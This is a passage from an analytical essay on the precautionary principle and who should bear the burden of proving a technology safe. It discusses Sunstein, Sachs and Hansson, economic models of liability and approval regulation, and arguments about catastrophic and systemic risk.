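Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and the best-known critic of strong precaution, accepts the Rio version but considers it a truism. He objects to the strong version because regulation also creates risks. Genetically modified crops might damage ecosystems, but banning them might increase hunger or pesticide use. Strict drug testing keeps dangerous medicines from patients but also delays useful ones. A principle that forbids any step that might cause serious harm therefore forbids both approving a technology and refusing it. In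 a passage that Sachs quotes, Sunstein calls the principle paralysing, "forbidding inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between".

Sunstein thinks people miss this problem because they notice only some risks. They pay attention to the dangers of a new chemical in the news, but not to the dangers of going without it. People also tend to trust nature, focus on the worst case however unlikely, and feel losses from change more strongly than losses from keeping things as they are. He wants regulators to compare the costs and benefits of each option, although he accepts a precautionary rule for some catastrophic risks.

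Sachs first replies that Sunstein is attacking a caricature. Sunstein defines the principle as requiring regulation whenever there is a "possible risk", even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Sachs's own version requires a serious threat and lets the proponent overcome the presumption. But Sunstein did not invent the extreme version. Sachs notes that the president of Friends of the Earth told a US Senate subcommittee in 2002 that the principle would stop risky activities "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Sunstein's argument works well against that demand.

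Sachs's second reply is that legislators already place the burden of proof on proponents without becoming paralysed. Every US state makes doctors prove their competence before they practise. Licensing reduces the supply of doctors, and about 65 million Americans lived in areas short of health professionals when Sachs was writing, but no state waits for evidence of harm before stopping untrained people from operating. Laws can also make exceptions for particular trade-offs. Governments negotiating a worldwide ban on the insecticide DDT exempted countries that register to use it against malaria-carrying mosquitoes. The EU's authorisation rules for dangerous chemicals similarly allow substances whose benefits outweigh their risks.

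These examples refute the claim that putting the burden of proof on the proponent makes decisions impossible, but they don't show that the burden did more good than harm in each case. Sachs also observes that the United States has a highly innovative drug industry despite strict premarket approval, but nobody knows how many more medicines it would have produced under a looser rule. Exceptions help most when somebody already knows what benefits a ban would eliminate. The negotiators could make an exception for DDT because they knew it controlled malaria, but they couldn't have made one for a useful product that no company had yet developed.

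The doctors' case is also easy because medical boards have long experience of what a competent doctor needs to know. A regulator may have no comparable standard for a new kind of technology. Sachs's principle doesn't supply one. It assigns the burden of proof but leaves the legislature to decide how much risk is acceptable and whether benefits count.

Sachs and Sunstein disagree less than their tone suggests. Sachs would allow a law that uses Sunstein's test, provided that the company has to show that the benefits exceed the risks. They disagree most when nobody can calculate the costs and benefits with confidence. Sunstein still wants the regulator to make its best estimate. Sachs thinks this demand itself causes paralysis, and points to the asbestos ban that a court struck down in 1991 because the EPA had not worked out the costs and benefits of milder rules. The example is a good one,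 but the EPA had the burden of proof in that case. It shows the danger of requiring a full analysis from whichever side has the burden, and that side could equally be the developer.

### Can anyone prove that something is safe?

Hathcock (2000), an official of a US trade association for food supplement makers, argues in *The Precautionary Principle* that strong precaution requires the impossible, because science can provide a high level of confidence but never certainty. To prove that a food has no risk at all, a company would have to prove a negative. Some supporters of strong precaution admit this difficulty. *Shifting the Burden of Proof*, from the environmental newsletter Rachel's, argued that regulators should assume new chemicals are harmful until companies have tested them thoroughly, but conceded that testing would still not prove any chemical safe, because people keep discovering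 new kinds of harm.

Hansson uses three imaginary chemicals to show how large the problem is. Each causes cancer in five of the 1,000 people exposed to it.

| Chemical | Type of cancer | Cases without exposure | Cases with exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A rare liver cancer | Almost none | 5 |
| B | Leukaemia | 10 | 15 |
| C | Lung cancer | 100 | 105 |

Doctors can identify the victims of chemical A, because hardly anyone else gets that cancer. For chemical B, they can't tell which five of the 15 patients would otherwise have stayed healthy. Hansson says a study would still detect the overall increase, but with 1,000 people this is borderline, since chance alone would produce 15 or more cases about 8% of the time. The five extra cases from chemical C can't be distinguished from chance, which would produce 105 or more cases in roughly a third of such groups even if the chemical were harmless.

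As a rule of thumb, Hansson says, studies of human populations reliably detect an increase in a disease only when it raises the existing rate by at least 10%. The lifetime risk of dying from a common disease such as lung cancer or heart disease is about 10%, so studies can miss an exposure that kills one person in 100. People usually propose 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million as the limit for an acceptable risk of death, and rarely more than 1 in 10,000. Even a sensitive study might therefore miss a risk 100 to 10,000 times larger than the limit. More data would help, but by the rule of three it would take 300,000 uses without harm to show that a risk is below 1 in 100,000, even for an injury that has no other cause.

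Working safety laws avoid this problem by requiring less than certainty, as US law does for medicines and food additives. Companies also don't have to observe a tiny risk directly. Toxicologists often find the highest dose that has no visible effect on animals and divide it by 100, a factor of ten for differences between species and another ten for differences between people. If the highest such dose for rats is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram a day. Hansson recommends combining safety factors like these with research into how a substance acts in the body.

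A company can therefore meet a burden of proof if the law sets a tolerable level of risk and regulators accept a method for estimating that risk. As with the colour additives, the company has then shown only that its product passed the best available tests. That is weaker than what most people mean by "safe", and the risk estimate can turn out to be wrong.

Hathcock also fears that officials will treat any remaining doubt as a reason to refuse, whatever the law requires. He reads the European Commission's 2000 guidance as extending precaution from cases with too little evidence to cases with "some uncertainty", which covers every case. The EU's later decision on titanium dioxide gives this worry some support, because it was based on scientists being unable to rule out DNA damage. Hathcock illustrates the cost with an EU limit on aflatoxin, a poison from mould. World Bank researchers predicted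 that the limit would prevent 1.4 deaths a year per billion people and cut African food exports by $670 million a year. Lost sales overstate the damage, since exporters might sell some of the food elsewhere, but the limit still seems very expensive for each life saved.

Sandin and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid taking precautions against remote possibilities. A law can require a minimum of evidence before precaution applies, as Sweden did in 1985 when it asked for a "reasonable scientific foundation". It can also exclude risks below a fixed level. They imagine a food colouring that gives each lifelong consumer a 1 in 10¹⁹ chance of cancer. If everyone on Earth ate it for life, the chance of a single case would be less than one in a billion, so a sensible threshold would exclude it. A threshold works when everyone agrees that a risk is tiny, but if they disagree, there is still the question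 of who has to show that the risk is below it.

Hansson's arithmetic implies that if a developer can't prove that a risk is below 1 in 100,000, a regulator usually can't prove that it is above that level either. The difficulty of proving safety is therefore a reason to set an achievable standard of proof, but it isn't a reason to put the burden on the regulator, because proving harm may be just as hard.

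### Who can afford to prove safety?

Safety testing is expensive, and a small company pays as much for a test as a large one. If testing a product costs €500,000, a company that sells €50 million of it spends 1% of that revenue on testing, while one that sells €1 million spends half. Critics of the EU's chemicals law warned that it could ruin many small and medium-sized companies. Established companies may even welcome a demanding rule that keeps rivals out.

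Sachs concedes that licensing can be costly, anticompetitive and open to political favouritism. His evidence that the cost is bearable is for the chemical industry as a whole. Estimates for the EU law ranged from €3 billion to €13 billion over 11 years, and even the high figure is about €1.2 billion a year, or 0.2% of a European chemical market worth €537 billion. That average doesn't address the concern about small companies. The EU law addresses it more directly by letting companies share test data and requiring fewer tests for products sold in small amounts.

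Legislators can also limit the full burden of proof to the most worrying products. Under Sachs's proposal, every manufacturer would supply basic data. A manufacturer would have to prove that the risk is acceptable only if its chemical has a dangerous property, such as causing cancer, or turns up widely in people's bodies. The European Commission expected about 1,500 of 30,000 registered chemicals to fall into the EU's strictest category.

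### What about the dangers of existing technology?

*The Proactionary Principle* argues that precaution ignores the risks people already face, including hunger, infection and other natural dangers. New products often replace something worse. If a safer pesticide is kept off the market until its safety is proven, while an older one stays on sale, the requirement can prolong the harm it was meant to prevent.

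Sachs replies that the bias toward existing products comes from how legislators write the rules. The 1976 US chemicals law exempted existing substances from review, which gave them an advantage even though the regulator had to prove its case. He would give makers of existing chemicals three to five years to supply the same data as makers of new ones. This is a good answer in principle but hard to carry out, because customers and workers depend on products already in use, and deadlines can slip for decades, as they did for American food colours.

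Requiring innovators to prove safety doesn't help at all with natural dangers, because a disease like malaria has no applicant who could be made to prove it safe. Sachs admits that his principle can't address risks that have no proponent, such as contagious disease and natural disasters. A regulator judging a new vaccine therefore has to count preventing the disease among the vaccine's benefits. If the law considers only the vaccine's own risks, the objection that it neglects natural dangers is correct.

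### What if regulators had to prove harm clearly?

Gregory Conko of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, would put a much heavier burden on the regulator. In the institute's *Reject the Precautionary Principle, a Threat to Technological Progress*, he proposes requiring authorities, where possible, to show "with clear and convincing evidence" that a new product will do more harm than good before they keep it off the market. In US law, that standard is stricter than "more probable than not" but weaker than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

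Conko's rule allows a product when there is no evidence, and often when there is some evidence of danger. Suppose "clear and convincing" means 75% confidence, and a regulator has good reason to think each of ten products has a 70% chance of doing more harm than good. All ten go on sale. On average, seven are harmful and three are beneficial, so if the harms and benefits are equal in size, the public would be better off with none of them.

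Holding developers to the same standard would be just as harmful. If they had to show with 75% confidence that their products do more good than harm, ten products that each had a 70% chance of being beneficial would all stay off the market, and the public would on average lose seven good products to avoid three bad ones. Conko says regulators should balance the risk of moving too quickly against the risk of "lingering too long in the past". A demanding standard of proof on either side prevents them from doing this.

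His rule also rewards companies that deliberately avoid testing, because their untested products stay on the market. More's principle has the same weakness. It allows restrictions only when harm is reasonably likely and severe, but nobody can estimate the likelihood until somebody has studied the product. More hopes that people will learn by using new technology. They often do when harm is quick and visible, but drivers used leaded petrol for decades before researchers measured what it did to children.

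A legislature could fix much of this by requiring developers to test their products and publish the results, while still requiring the regulator to justify any restriction. Companies would no longer benefit from not testing. But the regulator still couldn't justify a restriction when the tests were inconclusive. Judging by Hansson's figures, this would happen often when a product slightly raises the risk of a common disease.

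## What do economic models say about who should have to prove what?

Economists derive the standard of proof from how much good a product might do and how much damage. A rule that demands 75% confidence, whether from the developer or the regulator, ignores both amounts. Economists then ask who will pay for the evidence, because a company tests differently depending on what it stands to gain or lose from the results.

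### How sure should a regulator be?

Suppose a technology is good with probability *q*. It brings a benefit *B* if it is good and a loss *L* if it is bad, and blocking it brings neither. Allowing it is worth, on average,

*qB* − (1 − *q*)*L*,

which is positive when

*q* > *L* / (*B* + *L*).

If the possible loss equals the possible benefit, the threshold is 0.5, so the regulator should allow any technology that is more likely to be good than bad. If the loss is 99 times the benefit, the threshold is 0.99. A technology with a 98% chance of being good would then fail, because allowing it would, on average, cause a net loss equal to the possible benefit.

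Under the formula, a fixed standard of proof is right for only one ratio of damage from a bad product to benefit from a good one. If the regulator has to be 75% sure of harm to block a product, as under Conko's proposal, anything with more than a 25% chance of being good passes. That threshold is right only if the damage is a third of the benefit. If the developer instead has to show with 75% confidence that the product is good, the standard is right only if the damage is three times the benefit.

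*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) calls this threshold the "myopic cutoff" because it applies to someone who must decide immediately. If there is time for tests, the threshold also determines who has a reason to pay for them. Take a technology with a 90% chance of being good. If *L* equals *B*, it already meets the threshold, and only its opponents would gain from more evidence. If *L* is 99 times *B*, it falls short, and its developer needs evidence that raises the probability to 99%. One test could be enough, since if good products pass it 90% of the time and bad ones 2.5% of the time, a pass raises the probability from 90% to 99.7%.

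### When are lawsuits enough?

A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has to weigh the benefits and losses itself, so the law may not need to check its products in advance. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four conditions that determine whether liability or prior regulation works better:

- **Knowledge.** Liability has the advantage when companies understand their risks better than a regulator does, and regulation has it when the regulator knows more.
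- **Ability to pay.** A company can't lose more than it owns, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent a larger harm.
- **The chance of escaping a lawsuit.** Liability is also too weak when victims can't trace the harm to its source, or when each victim loses too little to sue.
- **Administrative costs.** Courts have work to do only when somebody sues, while a regulator has to check harmless companies as well.

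Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, formalises the first three. A company spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. Society wants the smallest possible total of *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. But a company that owns *y*, and that victims sue with probability *s*, minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) · *s* · min(*h*, *y*).

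Under liability, a company takes too little care if it might not be sued for the harm it causes or if its assets are worth less than that harm. A regulator doesn't know how much harm each company could do, so it sets a single standard that suits the average company.

Suppose that half of all companies could cause $28 million of harm and the other half $100 million, that victims always sue, and that the chance of an accident is 1/(1 + *x*), where *x* is in millions of dollars.

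| | Low-risk company spends | High-risk company spends | Average cost of care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | $4.3 million | $9 million | $14.29 million |
| One standard for all | $7 million | $7 million | $15.00 million |
| Liability, companies own $25 million | $4 million | $4 million | $16.80 million |
| Liability, companies own $81 million | $4.3 million | $8 million | $14.35 million |

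The standard is better than liability when companies are small and worse when they can pay for most of the damage. Shavell finds that using both is often best. The regulator can then set a lower standard, because the threat of lawsuits makes the riskier companies exceed it. If that threat is too weak to make any company exceed the standard, as with the $25 million companies, adding liability achieves nothing.

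Judged by these four conditions, liability is poorly suited to many harms that develop slowly, because victims often can't prove what made them ill. Shavell concludes that existing law broadly follows them, leaving everyday accidents mostly to the courts and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment.

But in the basic version of this model, each company already knows how much harm it could do. For a new technology, often nobody knows, and the law has to give somebody a reason to find out.

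### Testing before sale and learning after it

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a product that is either good or bad, and even its maker doesn't know which. The paper starts with an imaginary planner who makes every decision and wants the best result for society.

Before launch, the planner can pay for tests, whose results gradually raise or lower the probability *q* that the product is good. At any moment the planner can abandon the product, keep testing or launch it. After launch, the product does good or harm for as long as it stays on sale. Its use also provides evidence at no direct cost, though it may do so faster or slower than the tests did. The planner can withdraw the product at any time, but a withdrawn product can't return to testing.

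Under the best plan, the planner abandons the product if *q* falls to a low level during testing and launches it if *q* rises to a high one. After launch, the planner withdraws it if *q* falls to a third level between the other two.

Suppose these levels are 10%, 80% and 25%. A product that starts at 40% needs testing. If good results raise *q* to 80%, the planner launches it. If bad reports from users then lower *q* to 60%, the product stays on sale, although the planner would not launch a product at 60% that was still in testing. The planner withdraws it only if *q* falls to 25%.

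A product on sale therefore gets more benefit of the doubt than a new one. This can look like a bias towards existing products, but here it is part of the best plan, because withdrawal would end both the possible benefits and the supply of evidence. The withdrawal level is also below the simple threshold of *L*/(*B* + *L*). The model's equations imply that the planner withdraws the product when

*q* / (1 − *q*) = *f* × *L* / *B*,

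where *B* and *L* are the benefit and loss per year on sale, and *f* is a number below 1 that shrinks as learning speeds up. If *f* is one third and *L* equals *B*, the planner waits until *q* falls to 25%, when the simple threshold would be 50%. If *L* is 99 times *B*, the planner withdraws the product at about 97%, compared with a simple threshold of 99%.

### How each rule changes what a company tests

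In practice companies run the tests, and their interests differ from the planner's. In the model, a company earns the same profit from a good product as from a bad one, because customers can't tell them apart. With no regulation, it would launch the product immediately, without testing, and never withdraw it. A good product may also benefit society by more than the company's profit, as when a vaccine protects people who didn't buy it. The size of this extra benefit largely determines which rule works best.

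Under **liability**, the company pays in proportion to how long a bad product stays on sale. If the company captures all of the product's benefit, charging it for the full harm aligns its interests with society's, and no other rule is needed. If others share the benefit, the company bears all the costs but gets only part of the gain, so full liability would make it abandon products too early, launch them too late and withdraw them too soon. The best charge is then lower than the harm. Even so, the company gives up too quickly after bad results and launches too quickly after good ones, because it has less at stake than society and so values the evidence less.

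Under **withdrawal orders**, a regulator removes the product once the evidence is bad enough, but the company pays no compensation. Launching is therefore worth more to the company than under liability that leads to withdrawal at the same point, so the company tests for longer before giving up. In the case that Henry and colleagues concentrate on, it also launches on weaker evidence. But a company that waits for stronger evidence can expect more time on the market before a withdrawal order, and this incentive to wait can outweigh the incentive to launch on weaker evidence.

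With **prior approval**, the regulator sets the levels of *q* for launch and withdrawal, and the company decides only how long to keep testing. If the extra benefit is small, the company tests unpromising products for too long, because after approval it would get the full profit without paying for any harm. If the extra benefit is large, it gives up too soon.

| Extra benefit to society | Best combination of rules |
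|---|---|
| None | Liability for the full harm is enough |
| Small | Approval and withdrawal at the planner's levels, plus some liability |
| Large | Approval and withdrawal at more lenient levels, with no liability |

If only one rule is available, liability is better when the extra benefit is small and prior approval when it is large.

### Why approval should be lenient in this model

"Lenient" means the regulator approves a product at a slightly lower *q* than the planner would, and also lets it stay on sale at a lower *q*. If the planner would launch at 80%, the regulator might approve at 75%. Small departures from the best level do society little harm, because launching a product near that level is worth about as much as testing it further. But an easier standard makes success more likely, so companies keep testing products they would otherwise have dropped. Under the model, the regulator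 should therefore be lenient to encourage more testing.

Henry and colleagues' results support lenient approval in fewer cases than their summary, which states that approval should be lenient whenever regulators use it. When the extra benefit is small and liability is available, approval should be exactly as strict as the planner would make it. When the benefit is small but liability is not available, approval should be stricter, to discourage wasteful testing. Henry and colleagues also accept that research subsidies would weaken the case for leniency.

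As evidence that real regulators behave this way, they point out that the FAA delegates much of its work to manufacturers and that the 737 MAX took only 394 days to go from first flight to certification. But this doesn't show that regulators should behave this way, and the MAX is an awkward example because two of the planes crashed. The model also assumes that everyone sees the test results, but the FAA did not have full information about the MAX.

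The most important assumption is that the regulator can withdraw a product at no cost and that its harm then stops. That roughly fits a medicine patients take for a few days, but not asbestos, which keeps causing harm long after sales end.

### What if withdrawal is expensive?

Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, add a cost of undoing the decision. In their model, officials learn whether an activity is good only after it starts. They should block it beforehand only if it would do more harm than good on average and the cost of undoing it is above a certain level.

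Suppose a product brings a gain of 1 a year if it is good and a loss of 3 a year if it is bad. The first year of sales reveals which it is, and the later years together count nine times as much as the first. If the regulator can withdraw a bad product after a year at a cost of *k*, allowing it is worthwhile when

10*q* − (3 + *k*)(1 − *q*) > 0, or *q* > (3 + *k*) / (13 + *k*).

| Cost of withdrawal, *k* | Lowest *q* at which the regulator should allow the product |
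|---|---|
| 0 | 23% |
| 12 | 60% |
| 27 or more | 75% |

If withdrawing a bad product costs 27, that equals the harm it would do in the later years, so the regulator gains nothing by withdrawing it. The answer is then the same as under the simple formula, 3/(1 + 3), or 75%. When withdrawal is free, the regulator should allow even a product that is probably bad, because the chance of nine good years outweighs the risk of one year of harm.

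The cost of withdrawal can grow after launch, and companies have a reason to make it grow. Ottaviani and Wickelgren give the example of Facebook, which bought WhatsApp and then began integrating the two companies' systems, making a later break-up more expensive. This weakens the case for regulating only after launch. But the threat of a later reversal can deter a company from starting something useful, so a regulator may sometimes do better by promising in advance not to reverse its decision.

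### Should the company that does the research also decide?

In their 2019 model, Henry and Ottaviani ask how much power an evaluator should have over a company that pays for research. The company gains from approval whether or not the product is good. The evaluator, who represents the users, gains only if it is good, pays nothing for the research, and can't reverse an approval. They compare three arrangements:

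- The company decides when to stop its research and makes one request for approval, which the evaluator must accept or reject.
- The evaluator can keep asking for more evidence.
- The evaluator commits to a standard of proof before the research starts.

If research is free and delay does no harm, the committed standard is best, and giving the company the authority leads to too many false approvals. The company should have the authority instead if research is expensive enough. The evaluator asks for too much evidence because somebody else pays for it and because it ignores what the company would gain from approval, so the company abandons too many good products. Giving the company more authority reduces these false refusals by enough to outweigh any increase in false approvals. The result is similar when delay does a lot of harm.

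Even then, the company still bears the burden of persuasion. Users refuse a product unless *q* reaches the myopic cutoff, so the company has to produce enough evidence to reach it and gains only the right to stop there. This is an argument against open-ended demands for evidence more than against requiring proof. Both sides do better with a standard fixed in advance than with an evaluator who can always ask for more.

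The result also depends on the evaluator caring only about users. If the evaluator also counts the company's profits and research costs, a strict standard can be useful because it discourages companies from testing unpromising products on patients.

### Should the company or the regulator look for harm?

Testing for harm can also take staff and money away from developing the product. *Regulation and responsible innovation*, by Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, models this trade-off. In the model, each company divides its resources between making its product work and investigating the product's harm. The regulator can't keep up with new technology, so it can investigate or act only after the product enters the market. It can fine the company if someone has proved how much harm the product does, and it may have the power to ban the product without that proof.

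In the ideal outcome, whoever can investigate at lower cost takes the main responsibility for doing so. If moving a company's staff to safety research would greatly reduce its chance of developing a working product, the regulator should do most of the investigating. If the move would make little difference and investigation would be expensive for the regulator, the company should do most of it. Figueroa and colleagues put aerospace in the first group and digital platforms in the second. Aerospace is a doubtful example, since the 737 MAX showed how much a regulator can depend on the manufacturer's expertise.

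Whether the regulator should be allowed to ban a product without proof depends on the expected harm. In the model, the regulator cares about the public but ignores the company's profit. Suppose a product is worth 1 to the public and earns the company a profit of 1, for a total value of 2.

- If the expected harm is 0.8, the power makes no difference, because even this regulator would allow the product.
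- If the expected harm is 1.5, the law should withhold the power. The regulator would ban the product, although its total value exceeds the expected harm.
- If the expected harm is 2.5, the law should grant the power, because the product is not worth having unless somebody finds that the harm is smaller than expected.

With these powers and suitable fines and budgets, the regulator makes the best decisions available to it, but the company then has no reason to investigate. If the product would stay on sale without proof, investigating can only expose the company to a fine. If the product would be banned without proof, the company could keep it on sale by showing that the harm is tolerable, but it would gain nothing because the fine has to take the whole profit. With a smaller fine, a regulator that ignores profits would investigate too little.

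The law can therefore get companies to investigate only by accepting some worse decisions from the regulator. The table gives some numerical results for a product with the same total value of 2. Each figure for investigation is the probability that the investigation reveals the harm.

| Expected harm | Ideal: company investigates | Ideal: regulator investigates | Best achievable: company | Best achievable: regulator | Ban without proof? |
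|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.22 | 34% | 29% | 0% | 29% | No |
| 1.49 | 40% | 44% | 0% | 44% | No |
| 1.65 | 43% | 53% | 38% | 68% | Yes |
| 2.46 | 50% | 64% | 46% | 45% | Yes |

At an expected harm of 1.65, the product is still worth more than the harm it is likely to do, but the best achievable rule lets the regulator ban it if nobody has established how harmful it is, because the threat of a ban makes the company investigate. This supports Sachs's argument that companies test when they can't otherwise sell, but only when the expected harm is fairly large. Below that level, the losses from unnecessary bans outweigh the value of the extra evidence. At an expected harm below 1, the threat doesn't make the company investigate, because the company knows that the regulator would allow the product anyway.

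Figueroa and colleagues also conclude that the whole burden should never fall on the company, so they reject ordinary premarket approval as inefficient. That conclusion is weaker, because it assumes that a regulator can't act before launch but can always investigate afterwards. Drug regulators routinely review evidence before launch. The basic model also assumes that a product earns no profit and does no harm while the regulator investigates. But people can go on using a product for decades before a regulator reaches a conclusion, as they did with leaded petrol, and the model leaves out the harm done when an investigation starts late.

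Competition can lead each company to investigate even less. In one numerical example, a company without rivals devotes 47.5% of its resources to investigating harm. When two companies compete for the whole market and luck plays a large part in who wins, each devotes about 31%, but the chance that at least one discovers the harm rises to 52%. When luck matters little, a small lead in development decides the winner, and neither company investigates. The regulator then has to find the harm alone, after the product is on sale.

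## Does the answer change when the worst outcome is a catastrophe?

Post-market control relies on people noticing harm and then stopping it. Regulators managed both with leaded petrol, although it took decades. But some technologies carry a tail risk, a small chance of an extremely large loss. For example, an engineered virus might escape and cause a pandemic, or a fault might spread through a power grid that supplies a continent.

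When a technology could cause a catastrophe, the disaster itself may be the first convincing evidence of danger. Withdrawing the technology may then be useless, because nobody can recall a virus or an organism that breeds in the wild. Liability is also a weak deterrent, because a company worth $50 billion that might cause $10 trillion of damage can lose at most 0.5% of that amount.

A clean record is also weak evidence. By the rule of three, 70 years without a disaster are compatible with a yearly risk as high as about 4%, and it would take 30,000 such years to show that the risk is below 1 in 10,000. Selling a million copies of a device tests a million times whether a single copy catches fire, but only once whether they all fail together.

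### The value of waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) gave economists a reason to set a stricter test for irreversible steps. A government can't get a wild valley back after damming it, so preserving the valley for now lets it decide about the dam later, with better information. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open "quasi-option value".

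Suppose a government could release a self-spreading insect to control a crop pest, with a 60% chance of a gain of 100 and a 40% chance of a loss of 100. Releasing the insect now is worth 20 on average, so it passes the simple threshold test. But suppose a year of research would reveal which outcome would occur, and the delay would reduce the gain to 95. The government would then release the insect only if it was beneficial, so waiting would be worth 0.6 × 95 = 57 on average.

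This argument holds even without any special fear of disaster, but only if the government learns something from the research. If it knew no more after a year, waiting would only have delayed the benefits. Refusal can also be irreversible, since a later approval can't help a patient who died during the delay. The argument is strongest when approval is hard to reverse, refusal is easy to reverse, and more evidence is expected.

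### When the average loss has no clear limit

Benefits are hard to compare with expected losses when those losses depend mainly on events that nobody has seen. Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed how this can happen. If outcomes follow a bell curve of known width, their probability falls so fast as they get more extreme that analysts can ignore the most extreme ones. But analysts have to estimate the width from limited data. Averaging over all the widths that the data allow produces a "fat tail", where extreme outcomes remain much more likely than under a single bell curve. Collecting more data shrinks this tail but doesn't remove it.

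Weitzman combined the fat tail with the common assumption that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people get poorer. Suppose the chance of *n* successive tenfold falls in consumption is proportional to 1/*n*³. Eleven falls are then only about a quarter less likely than ten, but they make an extra dollar at least ten times as valuable as ten falls do. The expected value of protecting the future therefore grows without limit. Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem", and taken literally it means society should give up almost everything to insure against the catastrophe.

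The example also shows a weakness in the theorem. Ten tenfold falls would reduce an income of $10,000 to a millionth of a dollar, far below what anyone needs to survive. If the model sets a minimum level of consumption or a maximum loss, the expected loss becomes finite, although its size may depend heavily on the limit chosen. Nordhaus (2010) therefore argues that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on uncertainty and risk aversion. Weitzman (2011) replied to critics that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

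The theorem's basic ideas still hold despite the criticism. If most of the expected loss comes from extreme outcomes that have never been observed, neither a regulator nor a developer can produce a reliable cost-benefit analysis. The theorem is therefore a reason to take extreme outcomes seriously, but it doesn't settle which side should lose when nobody can calculate them.

### Systemic ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that if an action has a suspected risk of severe harm to public health or the environment worldwide, its proponents must show with near-certainty that it is safe. They would apply this rule only where harm can spread through a whole system and cause "ruin", a loss from which the system can't recover. They would leave local harms, however serious, to ordinary cost-benefit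 analysis.

They argue that the reasoning that makes a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin seem acceptable once would also justify taking it again. After 10,000 such risks, the chance that ruin has happened is 63%, and after 50,000 it is over 99%. They conclude that society should act as if total ruin were inevitable whenever there is a genuine risk of it.

That conclusion is too strong for a single decision or for risks that fall over time. If the first exposure carries a risk of 1 in 10,000 and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total never exceeds 1 in 5,000. The argument works best against a policy of accepting each new risk without tracking how many society has already taken.

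Their other main argument is that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite, and no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. But if refusing a technology also carries some chance of ruin, both options have infinite expected harm, and comparing them doesn't show which is better. Humanity will also not last forever in any case, so its loss would be enormous but finite.

Taleb and colleagues are more persuasive on evidence. Testing the parts of a complex system separately can miss what happens when they interact, and the stability of banks before 2008 misled people who relied on past data. Scientists can often tell whether harm could spread even when they can't predict exactly what it would be. They can examine how closely the system's parts are connected and whether any barriers would stop a failure from spreading.

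Nuclear power and genetically modified crops show how much depends on that judgment. Taleb and colleagues accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for nuclear power in small amounts, because researchers have studied its dangers extensively and an accident does mostly local damage. They want severe limits on genetically modified crops, because the crops can breed with wild plants and almost everyone eats them. By 2014 about 90% of US maize and 94% of soybeans were genetically modified.

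A gene can spread everywhere and still do no harm. Taleb and colleagues' nearest example of collapse is the Irish potato famine, which resulted from growing nearly identical plants and involved no genetic engineering. They would answer that nobody can list every way a complex system might fail. The disagreement is about whether the ability to spread is enough to put the burden on the developer, or whether somebody must also describe how spread could plausibly lead to ruin. Requiring that description seems better, since otherwise the rule would cover almost anything that people trade or copy around the world.

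### Sunstein's narrower principle

Sunstein, the legal scholar who called strong precaution paralysing, accepts a version of it for the worst cases. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives three reasons for taking precautions against worst-case outcomes. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians may delay without good reason when precautions cost money now and the benefits would come in the distant future. And officials sometimes face uncertainty, where they can't assign probabilities, rather than a risk they can calculate.

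The first two reasons are about correcting mistakes. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing ten million people has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths, and a regulator who ignores that risk because it is unlikely is miscalculating. Giving the loss its full weight may justify a restriction, but the same calculation must include what people would lose from the restriction.

The third reason can go further. If nobody can estimate the probabilities, officials might choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called "maximin". It favours refusal if approval could end in catastrophe while refusal would only mean forgoing a useful product. It doesn't help officials choose if both options could end in a similar catastrophe. Unlike Taleb and colleagues, Sunstein can therefore support precaution against catastrophes without always requiring the developer to prove near-certain safety.

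### When refusal is the dangerous choice

A technology that could cause a disaster may also prevent one. Research on dangerous viruses could start a pandemic through a laboratory accident, but it could also produce a vaccine that stops a natural one.

The OECD's *The PP and innovation* imagines a regulator with modern scientific knowledge deciding whether to approve the first steam engine. The regulator might refuse because of global warming, but refusal would also have prevented the industrial growth that lifted much of humanity out of scarcity. The chapter adds that debate about nuclear power often focuses on an extreme accident, although a country that gives up this low-carbon energy source often burns more fossil fuel instead.

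The OECD suggests pilots and periodic reviews instead of an all-or-nothing decision. These help when small failures resemble large ones. A trial of ten steam engines would have revealed exploding boilers but not global warming, which became a problem only because millions of people burned fossil fuels for two centuries.

Taleb and colleagues resist the argument that a new technology should be allowed because it might prevent a disaster. They compare using genetically modified crops against famine to playing Russian roulette to escape poverty, and they point out that society has safer ways to reduce hunger. They also warn that a new intervention may create new systemic risks, so they would rather remove the cause of the threat. This is good advice when people caused the threat and can stop, as with fossil fuels. But people can't remove the cause of an asteroid strike or a natural pandemic,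 and a new technology may be the only protection against them.

Delaying a useful technology causes harm even when it also prevents harm. If a product would save 10,000 lives a year, delaying it for a three-year test loses 30,000 lives, so the test is worthwhile only if it prevents a larger expected loss. A strict rule in one country may also move the activity to another with weaker controls, leaving the global risk the same or higher.

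Opponents could also block almost anything by inventing a tiny probability of an enormous loss. Suppose someone claims that a new phone signal has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth. The expected loss is eight deaths, and no practical experiment could rule out the claim. A supporter could just as easily claim a one-in-a-billion chance that the signal would save everyone. We can't use such numbers to decide anything, because nobody has a reason to prefer one to the other.

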